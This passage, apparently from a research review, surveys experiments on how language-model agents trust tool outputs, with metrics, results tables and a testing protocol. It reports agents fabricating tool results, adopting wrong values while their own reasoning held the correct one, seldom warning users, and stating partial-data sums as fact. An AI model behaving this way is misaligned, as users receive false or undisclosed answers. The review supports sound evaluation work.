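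The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In the molecule questions, the difference in accuracy between two models typically varied by 17 points across five phrasings of the instructions when the models had to call the tools, and by 2 points when the prompt supplied the report. Wang and Vemuri state that their prompt told the agent to consult its tools before answering. They measured what happened after the call, but such an instruction may well also make the agent more likely to accept the tool's output, so it probably inflates agreement.

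A tool changes which questions an agent gets wrong, so a comparison of the agent's confidence with and without the tool must also account for that. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) compares confidence only on questions that the model missed in every setting.

### Separating belief in the tool from a leaning

An agent that calls 95% of parts faulty whatever the predictor returns would have an adoption rate of 95% when the predictor wrongly returns "faulty" and 5% when it wrongly returns "sound", though neither rate reflects trust in the predictor.

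Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, met this difficulty with language models that audit program code using notes from an analysis tool. Some models flagged nearly every function as vulnerable, so false alarms could hardly push them further. The solution was to compare each false note with true notes about the same operations in the code. Applied to machine parts, the measures are:

assurance shift = P("sound" | false "sound") − P("sound" | true return), on faulty parts

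alarm shift = P("faulty" | false "faulty") − P("faulty" | true return), on sound parts

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Both shifts are zero for the agent that flags 95% of everything. Another agent might clear 10% of faulty parts after true returns and 40% after false assurances. It might flag 30% of sound parts after true returns and 40% after false alarms. Its shifts are then 0.30 and 0.10, and the asymmetry is 0.20. If the effects add up, half the sum of the shifts (0.20) is the push towards whatever the tool claims, and half the difference (0.10) is an additional push towards "sound".

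The asymmetry alone cannot explain that additional push. The agent may check alarms more carefully than assurances, or a false return of any kind may make it more lenient. Liu and Gao acknowledge that a strong leaning still limits how far verdicts can move in one direction. They also tested whether models follow notes that fit their leaning, but rejected this explanation because harmless changes to the prompt flipped verdicts about as often.

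### Changing only the stated confidence

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a confidence statement by keeping the prediction fixed and varying only the confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them an answer supposedly from another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could vary its stated accuracy independently of everything else.

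Bayes' rule again shows how much the agent's confidence should change. If an agent is 75% confident in its own choice and the adviser picks the other option, its confidence should fall to 56% when the adviser's accuracy is 70%, and to 25% when it is 90%. The agent should change its answer once the accuracy exceeds 75%. An agent that switches at every stated accuracy, or at none, is not using the stated accuracy. For compound K, a team could keep the returned value of −2.0 and lower the stated standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.22. A faithful agent should then all but rule out ethanol.

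Kumaran and colleagues also included a condition with no advice and the first answer hidden, which measures how often answers change by chance. Across conditions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. This difference matters for almost every test here, so anyone who wants an agent's unaided answer should collect it in a separate conversation.

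*Nudgeability* (2026) manipulates the agent's own confidence instead. It inserts a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into the agent's reasoning and measures how much more often the agent then uses a tool. Neither design shows whether an agent would notice that a predictor's stated confidence is false.

### Tracing claims and numbers to their source

An answer can be correct and still contain invented reasons. To test for this, a checker splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with the tool's output. In a reply about the solubility of compound K, "log S is −2.0" is copied from the output, "about 0.01 moles per litre" is calculated from it, and "its rings stack tightly" has no source in it.

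An agent's answer may match a tool's output because the agent already knew the fact, not because it relied on the tool. To test for reliance, researchers can remove the cited evidence and run the agent again. *TRACER* (2026) lists citations that stay the same when the evidence is removed as a common failure of tool-using agents.

Numbers are easier to trace than reasons because a simple program can search the tool outputs for every number in the answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a check that rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output. It recalculates sums and averages first, so that it does not count a correct total as fabricated.

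But a number can appear in the source and describe something else. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, asked agents how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, a figure that really is in a filing, but for one member firm. The group held 2,854,645. Zhu and colleagues score the value and its meaning separately. With V = 1 if a number matches its source, and B = 1 if the agent attaches it to the right entity, quantity, period, unit and scope, the error rate over N numbers is

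right number, wrong account = (1/N) Σ V(1 − B)

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that a simple search accepts 87–95% of such misattributed numbers in papers written by research agents. Their checker also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. It repeats this comparison for ten false values close to the real one, and certifies the number only if its match is good enough and better than all ten. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. They could also trace most of the numbers it did not certify, so a missing certification is a reason to check a number more closely but not evidence that it was invented.

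A checker also needs a rule for which files count as evidence. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a system for financial agents, excludes files that the model has written or edited, since an agent could otherwise cite its own file as evidence for a number it made up. None of these three studies traced numbers to a trained predictor. Tracing should be easier in that case, because a predictor returns a few labelled fields for a known input.

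### Skipped, ignored and fabricated results

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent failed to call a tool, ignored the result or added to it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these failures with 1,000 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks, the agent needs a tool, which returns a value that differs from what a model would probably remember. The other 250 are controls that the agent should answer directly.

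Each model first decides whether to call a tool. If it does, it receives the prepared return and must then write its answer without further calls. A response to a task that needs a tool gets one of four labels: clean use, skipped call, ignored result, or fabricated output, which means invented structured details such as a date or status. On the controls, Soni counts needless calls. The table gives six of the 19 models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026:

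| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Needless calls (controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

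Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have almost the same clean-use rate but need different fixes. After calling a tool, GPT-5.4-Mini ignored the result in 6.4% of cases and Qwen3.6-27B in 0.8%. For most models, though, skipped calls were by far the largest problem. Two models that Soni left out of the ranking made no valid calls, yet their answers sometimes attributed plausible values to a tool.

Soni's ToolFailBench counts following the tool as correct. Yang and colleagues also gave agents tool results that conflicted with what the models knew, but counted following them as the failure. An agent that believes every result would therefore never ignore one in ToolFailBench, but would do badly on Yang and colleagues' test. Soni's choice is sensible for stock prices, which change after a model's training, and agents ignored results most often in finance. But ToolFailBench bans further calls, so an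 agent can't check a strange value. Its fabrication label also covers only structured details, so a low fabrication rate is little evidence of how often agents invent causes.

### Checking the judge

Language models often score these tests. Kaynar and colleagues had two of them sort agents' failures into categories such as retry loops, drift and fabrication. The two judges agreed on 67% of runs, with a κ of 0.58 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). When the same judges only had to compare the final answer with the truth and label it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94%, with a κ of 0.91.

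Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, so some human labels are necessary. Yang and colleagues found that their judge of web-search answers agreed with people on 98.5% of 200 cases. Scorers that use fixed rules need checking too. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of error in theirs, and correcting them raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers scored as having the right meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, though its answers had not changed. Even after the corrections, a financial analyst rejected 11 of 14 sampled group totals whose meaning the scorer had marked as right.

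### A protocol for a team's own predictor

1. Collect past cases with known outcomes that the predictor did not train on, and run the raw predictor on all of them. In the example with machine parts, only 14 of 100 cases counted towards the override rate, and the 95% confidence interval around 71% runs from 45% to 88%. About 700 cases would narrow it to roughly nine points either side.
2. Run the agent on each case in separate conversations: without the tool, with a placebo, with the real return in the prompt, and with the tool available as normal. Repeat each run several times, and use at least two phrasings of the instructions, one of which does not order the agent to use the tool.
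3. Add altered returns, including errors that the predictor or the language model tends to make. Give half of them a clue that the agent could notice, such as a conflicting measurement or an input outside the validity range. Adoption that barely falls when the clue appears is good evidence of overtrust.
4. Put false alarms and false assurances on matched cases, and keep enough correct returns in the mix that blanket distrust lowers the score.
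5. Hold some predictions fixed and change only the stated probability or interval.
6. Record every call. Calculate adoption, override, switch fraction and the two directional shifts, or the weight of advice for quantities. Report accuracy next to always following the predictor, never following it, and a simple average where the answers are numbers.
7. Trace each reported number to a particular call, and check its unit, case, interval and limits. List the claims that have no source.
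8. Have people label 100 to 200 of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts, and include answers that it passed.
9. Fix the main comparison and the acceptable error rates before the final run, then run it on cases that nobody used while adjusting the prompts.

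## Experiments in which a tool returns a wrong answer

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models with a broken calculator. Each prompt contained one of 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and a result altered by replacing one digit, adding or removing digits, or reversing the sign. The models are now old, but later experiments still follow this basic design.

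| Model | Best accuracy without a calculator | With a correct calculator | With a broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

All five models did worse with the broken calculator than with no calculator. They tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also found that tool-using agents that benefited from reliable results could do worse with persistently misleading results than with no task evidence.

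Yet the models could often recognise the errors. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of results correctly when it only had to accept or reject them and half were correct. The models also did better when warned. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 solved 46% of the problems despite the broken calculator, and 81% when the prompt added that the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers.

The numerical size of an error was a poor predictor of whether the models rejected it. The number of characters that differed from the correct answer was a better predictor. By that measure, changing 123 to −123 (one character) is a smaller error than changing it to 119 (two characters).

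### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 agents that call the tool themselves. The agents answered 418 factual questions using web search results that a language model had rewritten to support a wrong answer. They used a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the task) to summarise papers and novels from short reports, some of which contained a false claim. They also used a code executor to solve 300 arithmetic problems by running Python programs whose printed output the researchers had altered.

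| Tool | Planted error | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added to true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Number wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
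| Code executor | Number wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Some of this reliance was reasonable. Many of the plausible wrong answers in the search test had once been correct, such as the name of a former German chancellor, and a model with old training data should usually defer to a search engine on who holds an office now. Every search result that addressed the question had also been rewritten, so the agents saw no source that disagreed. Agents adopted wrong answers more often for fast-changing facts (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%). They accepted the sub-agent's false claims in 24.0% of cases for well-known older papers and in 55.4% for papers published after the models' training.

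But the override rate was still 53.9% on facts that never change, where the agents had no reason to abandon their original answers. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

### Wrong numbers from a code executor

The code executor is the closest of the three tools to a predictor, because it returns numbers. For a printed number o, the agent received

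o′ = s · o · rᵈ, with r = 1 + p/100

Here s is +1 to keep the sign or −1 to flip it, d is +1 to make the number larger or −1 to make it smaller, and p sets the size of the error in percent. Yang and colleagues drew p on a logarithmic scale, between 1 and 100 for moderate errors and between 101 and 10,000 for large ones. Half of the moderate errors therefore have a p of 10 or less, while a typical large error multiplies or divides the correct answer by about 11. One problem asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. With p = 10, the agent might receive 7.751, 6.406, −7.751 or −6.406.

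Raising the typical p from about 10 to about 1,000 reduced mean adoption by less than a third, from 35.5% to 24.5%. Adoption varied widely between models. Gemini-3.7-Flash adopted 8.3% of moderate errors and 0.7% of large ones, whereas GPT-5.4-nano adopted large errors almost as often as moderate ones (54.7% against 60.4%). Skill at arithmetic did not prevent adoption, since GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool.

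A reversed sign had a much larger effect. Agents adopted 56.3% of moderately wrong numbers with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong one. The operation mattered too:

| Operation | Adoption of moderate errors |
|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0% |
| Remainder (modulo) | 15.8% |
| Division | 36.6% |
| Multiplication | 42.7% |
| Exponentiation | 48.0% |
| Logarithm | 57.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B adopted every one of the wrong logarithms, although about half had the wrong sign.

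How much of this is overtrust depends on how reliable an agent should expect the executor to be. Suppose the agent's own arithmetic is right 95% of the time and it assumes that the executor fails once in a thousand runs. If the two disagree, the chance that the agent is right is only about 2%, so it should follow the executor, even on a problem that it would have solved correctly alone. But a competent agent is almost never wrong about the sign. If it errs on the sign once in 100,000 problems and the executor returns the opposite sign, the chance that the agent's sign is right is about 99%, so it should keep its own. The 14.7% for reversed signs is therefore better evidence of overtrust than the 56.3%.

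The agents could also have easily tested the executor. Within each problem, it multiplied every printed number by the same error factor on every call, so rerunning a program gave the same wrong result and seemed to confirm it. Printing the number 1 would have revealed the factor.

#### The same number from a user

In a further test with six of the models, Yang and colleagues put the executor's wrong output in the user's message instead of the tool's result. Mean adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, and the override rate from 39.4% to 0.2%. When the number appeared under the heading "Context", adoption was 3.8%. The other two tools showed no such drop. Adoption of wrong search results was 75.4% through the tool and 77.4% through the user's message, and adoption of the sub-agent's wrong reports was 39.0% and 36.7%, respectively.

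This fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that models give their own arithmetic less weight when a tool supplies the other value. But the instructions also differed. With the executor, they said "Use the tool to solve the problem", and without tools they said "Solve the problem yourself". The search version of this comparison used the no-tool instructions whenever the information came from the user. If the arithmetic version did too, part of the drop comes from models following their instructions. A model without an executor also has to do the calculation itself, which gives it an answer to compare with the user's number, while an agent that hands the calculation to a tool may never produce its own answer.

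Whatever the explanation, a team that tests its agent by pasting predictions into the prompt could badly underestimate how readily the agent accepts the same predictions from a tool.

#### Longer problems

Yang and colleagues also gave seven models 871 mathematical word problems, with a tool whose errors were moderate and never reversed the sign. On average, the models adopted 21.5% of the wrong values, a much lower rate than on the single operations. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, adopted 33.4% of wrong values on the word problems, compared with 78.9% of wrong values with the right sign on the single operations. One plausible reason is that working through a word problem gives an agent a rough idea of the answer.

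Models also adopted wrong results at a high rate on tasks that combined two tools. Six models had to look up a literary fact, convert it to a number with a table and then do a calculation with an executor. They solved over 98% of the tasks when both tools returned correct results. When both returned wrong results, they solved 26.2% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if web search did, and they adopted more than half of the executor's wrong results.

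### Noticing an error without acting on it

Two of the Qwen models expose the full reasoning they write before an answer, so Yang and colleagues could check whether it mentioned a problem. The table covers only runs in which the model went on to adopt a moderate error from the code executor:

| Model | Runs | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning contains the correct value | Answer warns the user |
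|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

In most of these runs, the model had written down the right answer and still gave the wrong one. The conflict column probably overstates doubt about the value itself, since it includes remarks about rounding or formatting. The table also leaves out runs in which the model noticed and corrected the error, so it does not show how often the model fails to correct an error it has noticed. Reasoning seems to help overall. The larger Qwen model adopted 37.9% of the executor's moderate errors without extended reasoning and 19.2% with it.

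The two GPT models in this analysis mentioned a conflict in only 4% and 14% of the comparable runs. But OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, so these figures are weak evidence that the models missed the errors.

Users rarely learned of the doubts. Across web search and code execution, 4.2% of the answers that contained a wrong value included a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and excluding that model, the share was 1.5%.

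The models' internal activity also contained signs of the errors. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on three models' activations, recorded after the executor returned its first result. In runs where the model accepted the result, the classifiers separated wrong results from correct ones almost perfectly.

Agents may stay silent because training has made a number their default answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested this with a database of 400 records. Agents had to find out how many records met two or three conditions. The server sometimes ignored or misread a condition and returned a plausible but wrong count. Ordinary software can catch many such errors, because the number of records that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet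 A.

When a count failed this check and the software warned the agent, the agent still reported the count in 64.4% of cases. But its average stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the prompt also allowed the agent to answer that the count "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%.

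A tendency to answer by default cannot fully explain the Qwen results. Those models also had to finish with a number, but in most cases their reasoning already contained the correct one. The instruction to use the tool may have led them to give the tool's answer instead.

### Results for stronger models

The 14 models are mostly small or inexpensive ones. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the search test with plausible wrong answers on four stronger models as well, using 90 of the questions:

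| Model | Accuracy without search | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 models, but each question had only one run with search and one without. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%, so the ranking of the four models is unreliable. None of the four did the arithmetic test, and wrong numbers may not override their correct answers as often as wrong search results do. Gemini-3.7-Flash's override rate was 21.3% with search but 7.1% with the executor.

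Dip and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on the database task. Without any check, 70.2% of their answers were wrong when the server had a fault, compared with 74.0% for seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download). This small difference is not surprising, because the server returned only a count, which gave no sign of the fault, and an agent had to think of running extra queries to find it. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost perfectly in Chu and Huang's scenarios, but there the text gave the likely reliability of each partner. The database result shows that greater general ability did little to prompt the models to look for a hidden fault, but not how they would treat a number that looks wrong. None of these experiments includes a GPT-6 model.

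### Errors with and without a warning

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared tool failures that come with an error message to silent errors, using 24 multi-step tasks such as booking travel or managing files. In each trial with a fault, one tool call failed. Either the call produced an error message because the tool timed out, was missing or rejected a parameter name, or it returned a wrong value without a message. Wrong numbers were off by 20 to 60 percent. The study tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family.

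The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and in 58.8% of trials with a silent error. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. If false alarms were equally common in the other trials, the agents actually noticed about 88% of the errors with a message and 44% of the silent ones.

Kaynar and colleagues found a similar contrast in what agents tell the user. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents honestly reported the failure in 78.1% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, they stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. DeepSeek-V4 was the most reliable of the four models tested, but it still gave false answers in 27.2% of the runs with partial data. In 91% of runs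 with partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once.

Reasoning models had no clear advantage in Kraishan's trials. They reported faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they reached the intended end state about equally often. This seems to contradict the lower adoption rates of the reasoning versions of Qwen, but the reasoning models in Kraishan's trials may have noticed some faults without reporting them. Kraishan counted an error as noticed only if the agent said so, and the Qwen models often mentioned a conflict in their reasoning without telling the user.

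*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added disturbances to existing tests and measured the effect on task success in 24 models. Some disturbances came from users, such as contradictory instructions, and others from tools, such as failed calls, incomplete responses and false information. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. Disturbances from tools typically lowered it by 20–30%, and those from users by about 10%. Failed calls, which agents nearly always notice, were the most harmful kind.

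This result is compatible with Kraishan's because success depends on more than noticing a fault. An agent that sees that a booking service is down may still have no way to make the booking. Conversely, the silent errors in Kraishan's trials hardly affected the final state of files and bookings. That state matched the one from a fault-free run in 60.4% of cases, while two fault-free runs matched each other in 63.3%. But Kraishan did not score whether the agent repeated the wrong value to the user, so agents could often adopt wrong numbers and still have a high success rate on such tasks.

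Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models tend to be less robust, because they construct elaborate justifications for false information. Their scores give only mixed support for this. On τ²-Bench, one of the benchmarks, the two Claude and two GLM models tested both with and without reasoning all lost a smaller share of their score to tool disturbances with reasoning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score, for example, fell from 0.73 to 0.57 with reasoning and from 0.71 to 0.48 without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost slightly more with reasoning. The disturbances were also unusually hard, because the researchers refined the instructions for generating them to do as much damage as possible to a strong model, OpenAI's o3, while leaving the tasks solvable.

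### From planted errors to a predictor's own

Researchers can plant errors in a tool's output to separate the effects of an error's size and sign, which would be hard to do with natural errors. Their results are good evidence that a wrong output can cause a wrong answer, and that some agents pass on numbers they have already found reason to doubt.

The rates themselves are unlikely to carry over to predictors. A code executor almost never makes arithmetic errors, so an agent has good reason to trust it. A predictor such as the one for the fictitious compound K is typically off by 0.8 log units, a factor of about six. An agent that knew this might reject far more of the predictor's outputs, but one that treats every tool like a calculator would overtrust the predictor even more than it overtrusts the executor.

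Planted errors may also be the wrong size. If a researcher multiplied K's log S of −2.0 by 1.1, a typical moderate error, the result would be −2.2. This is well within the predictor's usual error, so an agent that accepted it would have done nothing wrong. Reversing the sign would give +2.0, or 100 moles per litre. Even for the lightest compounds in the predictor's range, that is ten kilograms dissolved in each litre, which any agent should reject. The errors that matter most in practice lie between these extremes. A prediction for an unusual molecule might be wrong by one or two log units and still look ordinary. The only clue may be that the molecule falls outside the training data, and randomly scaling predictions does not reproduce that clue.

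Natural errors also tend to occur on unfamiliar cases, where the agent's knowledge is probably weak too. An override rate counts only the cases that the agent can solve alone, so it may leave out many cases where a predictor fails.

Some experiments have used errors that arise without anyone tampering with the tool's output. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research databases mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request without warning, and that some of the counts they returned were up to 691 times too large. When the researchers changed the name of one search filter in the documentation of nine real databases, agents without a check gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs. These errors are natural software faults, but they result from misread requests rather than the limits of a trained model.

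Sun and colleagues tested how GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro judged the output of a trained image-recognition network that identifies the objects in a household robot's view. The two language models saw the image, the robot's task and the network's output, and had to reject the output only if it missed or confused something important for the task. Their main problem was undertrust. They often recognised that the network had made mistakes, but they also rejected many outputs whose mistakes were harmless, and even most outputs with no mistakes.

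## Experiments in which the tool is a fallible model or analyser

GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro judged an image-recognition network that made its own mistakes, but they only had to accept or reject its output. Wang and Vemuri let an agent call a trained classifier and then give its own answer to the question. Their experiment is the closest to an agent consulting a risk score or a property predictor.

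### An agent with a classifier

The agent had to sort research papers into 40 subject areas. The roughly 169,000 papers form a network in which each citation is a link. Wang and Vemuri trained a graph neural network to predict a paper's subject from its own features and those of the papers linked to it, then froze its weights. The agent could make three kinds of call to this classifier. One returned a paper's predicted subject with a confidence, another returned the probability of a link between two papers, and the third returned an anomaly score for a paper. According to the agent's instructions, a higher anomaly score meant the classifier was more likely to be wrong about the paper.

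Wang and Vemuri compared four set-ups:

- the agent with the classifier
- the agent with a lookup tool, which listed up to ten linked papers and gave the correct subject of those in the training data
- the classifier alone
- the agent alone, with only the paper's title and the start of its abstract

The table groups the test papers by how many of their linked papers share their subject, because the classifier does better when most do. It gives accuracy for the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters), averaged over five runs with 50 papers per group. "Best choice" counts a paper as correct if the agent got it right in any of its three set-ups.

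| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent with classifier | Classifier alone | Agent with lookup | Agent alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

The agent's answer matched the classifier's in 97.6% of cases in the first two groups and 99.2% in the last. Only 17–37% of its answers matched those the same model gave without tools. In 83% of queries, the agent used only one of its six allowed calls, read the label and answered. It therefore rarely asked for the anomaly score.

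The results were similar on a network of 11,700 Wikipedia articles about computer science, divided into ten subjects. Agreement was 96–100%. The oracle gap between the best choice and the agent with the classifier was largest where few linked articles shared a subject (23 points) and smallest where most did (3 points). Among the research papers, the gap instead grew from 12 to 18 to 22 points as more linked papers shared a subject.

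### Was the agent wrong to copy?

The classifier was much more accurate than the agent alone in every group. If their errors were independent, the classifier was right in 69–77% of the cases where only one of them was right. An agent that could not tell good predictions from bad ones would have done best to copy them all, so the 98% agreement need not reflect blind trust.

The oracle gap makes the agent look worse than it was. The agent with the classifier could not call the lookup tool, which belonged to a separate set-up, although Wang and Vemuri treat the tool as an alternative that the agent had and did not use. Choosing among the three versions' answers was also hard, and their own routing rules brought no overall gain.

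The paper gives no figures on how well the anomaly score predicts the classifier's errors, so it is also unclear what the agent lost by ignoring the score. An agent that sees only one score could hardly tell whether it was high.

The prompt's output format, like its order to consult tools, probably raised agreement with the label. It allowed only one line per step, either a call or an answer, so the agent had no room to write out reasons for and against the label. Without an order to consult tools, even a model that accepts their outputs too readily may fail to use a good source. In *Nudgeability*, models could consult a free oracle that was always right, yet they answered 19–96% of problems without it. The rate was highest, at 64–96%, on questions that require combining several facts.

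The experiment shows that the agent added almost nothing to the classifier. It copied the classifier's label as readily where the classifier was right 30% of the time as where it was right 71% of the time, and it seldom looked for a reason to doubt the label. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent would also copy a prediction that contradicted strong evidence of its own, because it had little such evidence on this task.

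### Does deference grow with capability?

Wang and Vemuri conclude that more capable models defer more completely. Leaving aside the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which rarely managed a call, the three other sizes gave these results:

| Model size (parameters) | Agreement with classifier | Gap, under 30% same subject | Gap, 30% to 70% | Gap, 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60% | 5 points | 17 points | 23 points |
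| 3 billion | 97% | 9 points | 18 points | 12 points |
| 7 billion | 98% | 12 points | 18 points | 22 points |

The difference between 97% and 98% is within the noise, so the trend in agreement depends on the difference between the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models. The 1.5-billion model scored 12 to 28 points below the classifier, so its departures from the classifier did not reflect good judgement. A simpler explanation is that the larger models were better at following the procedure and copying the label.

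For papers with mostly same-subject links, the gap grew from 12 to 22 points between the two larger models, and it grew in all five runs. Accuracy with the classifier continued to track the classifier's own accuracy, while the larger model did better both alone and with the lookup tool. A developer who gives a stronger model the same predictor can therefore miss out on the stronger model's gains in accuracy.

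Model family mattered more than size. With English instructions in place of the original Chinese ones, Qwen2.5-7B still agreed with the classifier 98% of the time. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, also 7B models, called the classifier readily but agreed with it in only 53% and 60% of cases. Their accuracies were 32% and 36%, compared with the classifier's 49%. These two agents undertrusted the classifier, or at least failed to use it well.

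Evidence from larger models mostly points the other way. The planted-error experiments of Yang and colleagues included five pairs of models that differed mainly in size, each tested with three tools. The larger model adopted fewer plausible errors in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The difference was sometimes large, as when Gemma-4-31B adopted 22.5% of the false claims in a sub-agent's reports and Gemma-4-12B adopted 61.4%. However, GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more of the code executor's wrong numbers than GPT-OSS-20B did.

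Wang and Vemuri counted agreement with all predictions, right or wrong, while Yang and colleagues counted only the adoption of wrong ones. A model with better judgement could therefore agree more often with a good predictor and still adopt fewer of its mistakes. All the Qwen2.5 models are also far weaker than current agents, so the claim that more capable models defer more has little support beyond very small models. None of these comparisons gave a frontier model a trained predictor to call.

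### Assurances and alarms from a code analyser

Whether an agent checks a tool's output may depend on the output's content. Liu and Gao tested this with language models that audit program code for security flaws. They used pairs of functions, each consisting of a vulnerable function and the same function after programmers had fixed it. An analyser listed each function's risky operations, such as reading an array element, along with the checks that protect them and the checks that are missing.

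Liu and Gao created false assurances by taking a vulnerable function and replacing the true note about a missing check with an invented guarantee. In one such note, they claimed that line 12 checked an index before the program used it, when line 12 only returned an error code. They created false alarms by taking a fixed function and adding a note that the new check was missing. The models received the complete function, so they could refute either kind of note by reading the code. The notes were part of the prompt, and the models did not call the analyser themselves.

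False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-Flash, 13 for Qwen3.7-Max and 11 for DeepSeek-chat. These drops are relative to detection after true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 11 model configurations and sometimes raised it. DeepSeek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions after true notes and 79% after false alarms. The false alarms led it to examine the flagged operation, where it found the check that had been reported missing.

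Liu and Gao developed their measure of asymmetry on four configurations, then fixed a hypothesis before testing seven new models. False assurances moved the new models' verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 0.11, on a scale where 1 means every verdict changed. False alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06, the opposite of what the alarms claimed. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 after rounding (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24), and six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry.

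The models' written answers show a similar difference. The table gives the share of answers that said a false note was wrong:

| Model | Disputed false alarms | Disputed false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Flash, with reasoning | 49% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 26% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53% | 58% |
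| Qwen-Plus | 36% | 45% |

These rates are underestimates, because the phrase search used to count disputes missed roughly a quarter of them. The two models at the bottom are exceptions. Kimi K2.6 flagged most functions regardless of the notes, and neither false alarms nor false assurances affected its answers. Qwen-Plus disputed assurances more often than alarms. False assurances did not mislead it on these functions, but they lowered its detection rate from 89% to 78% on a later set.

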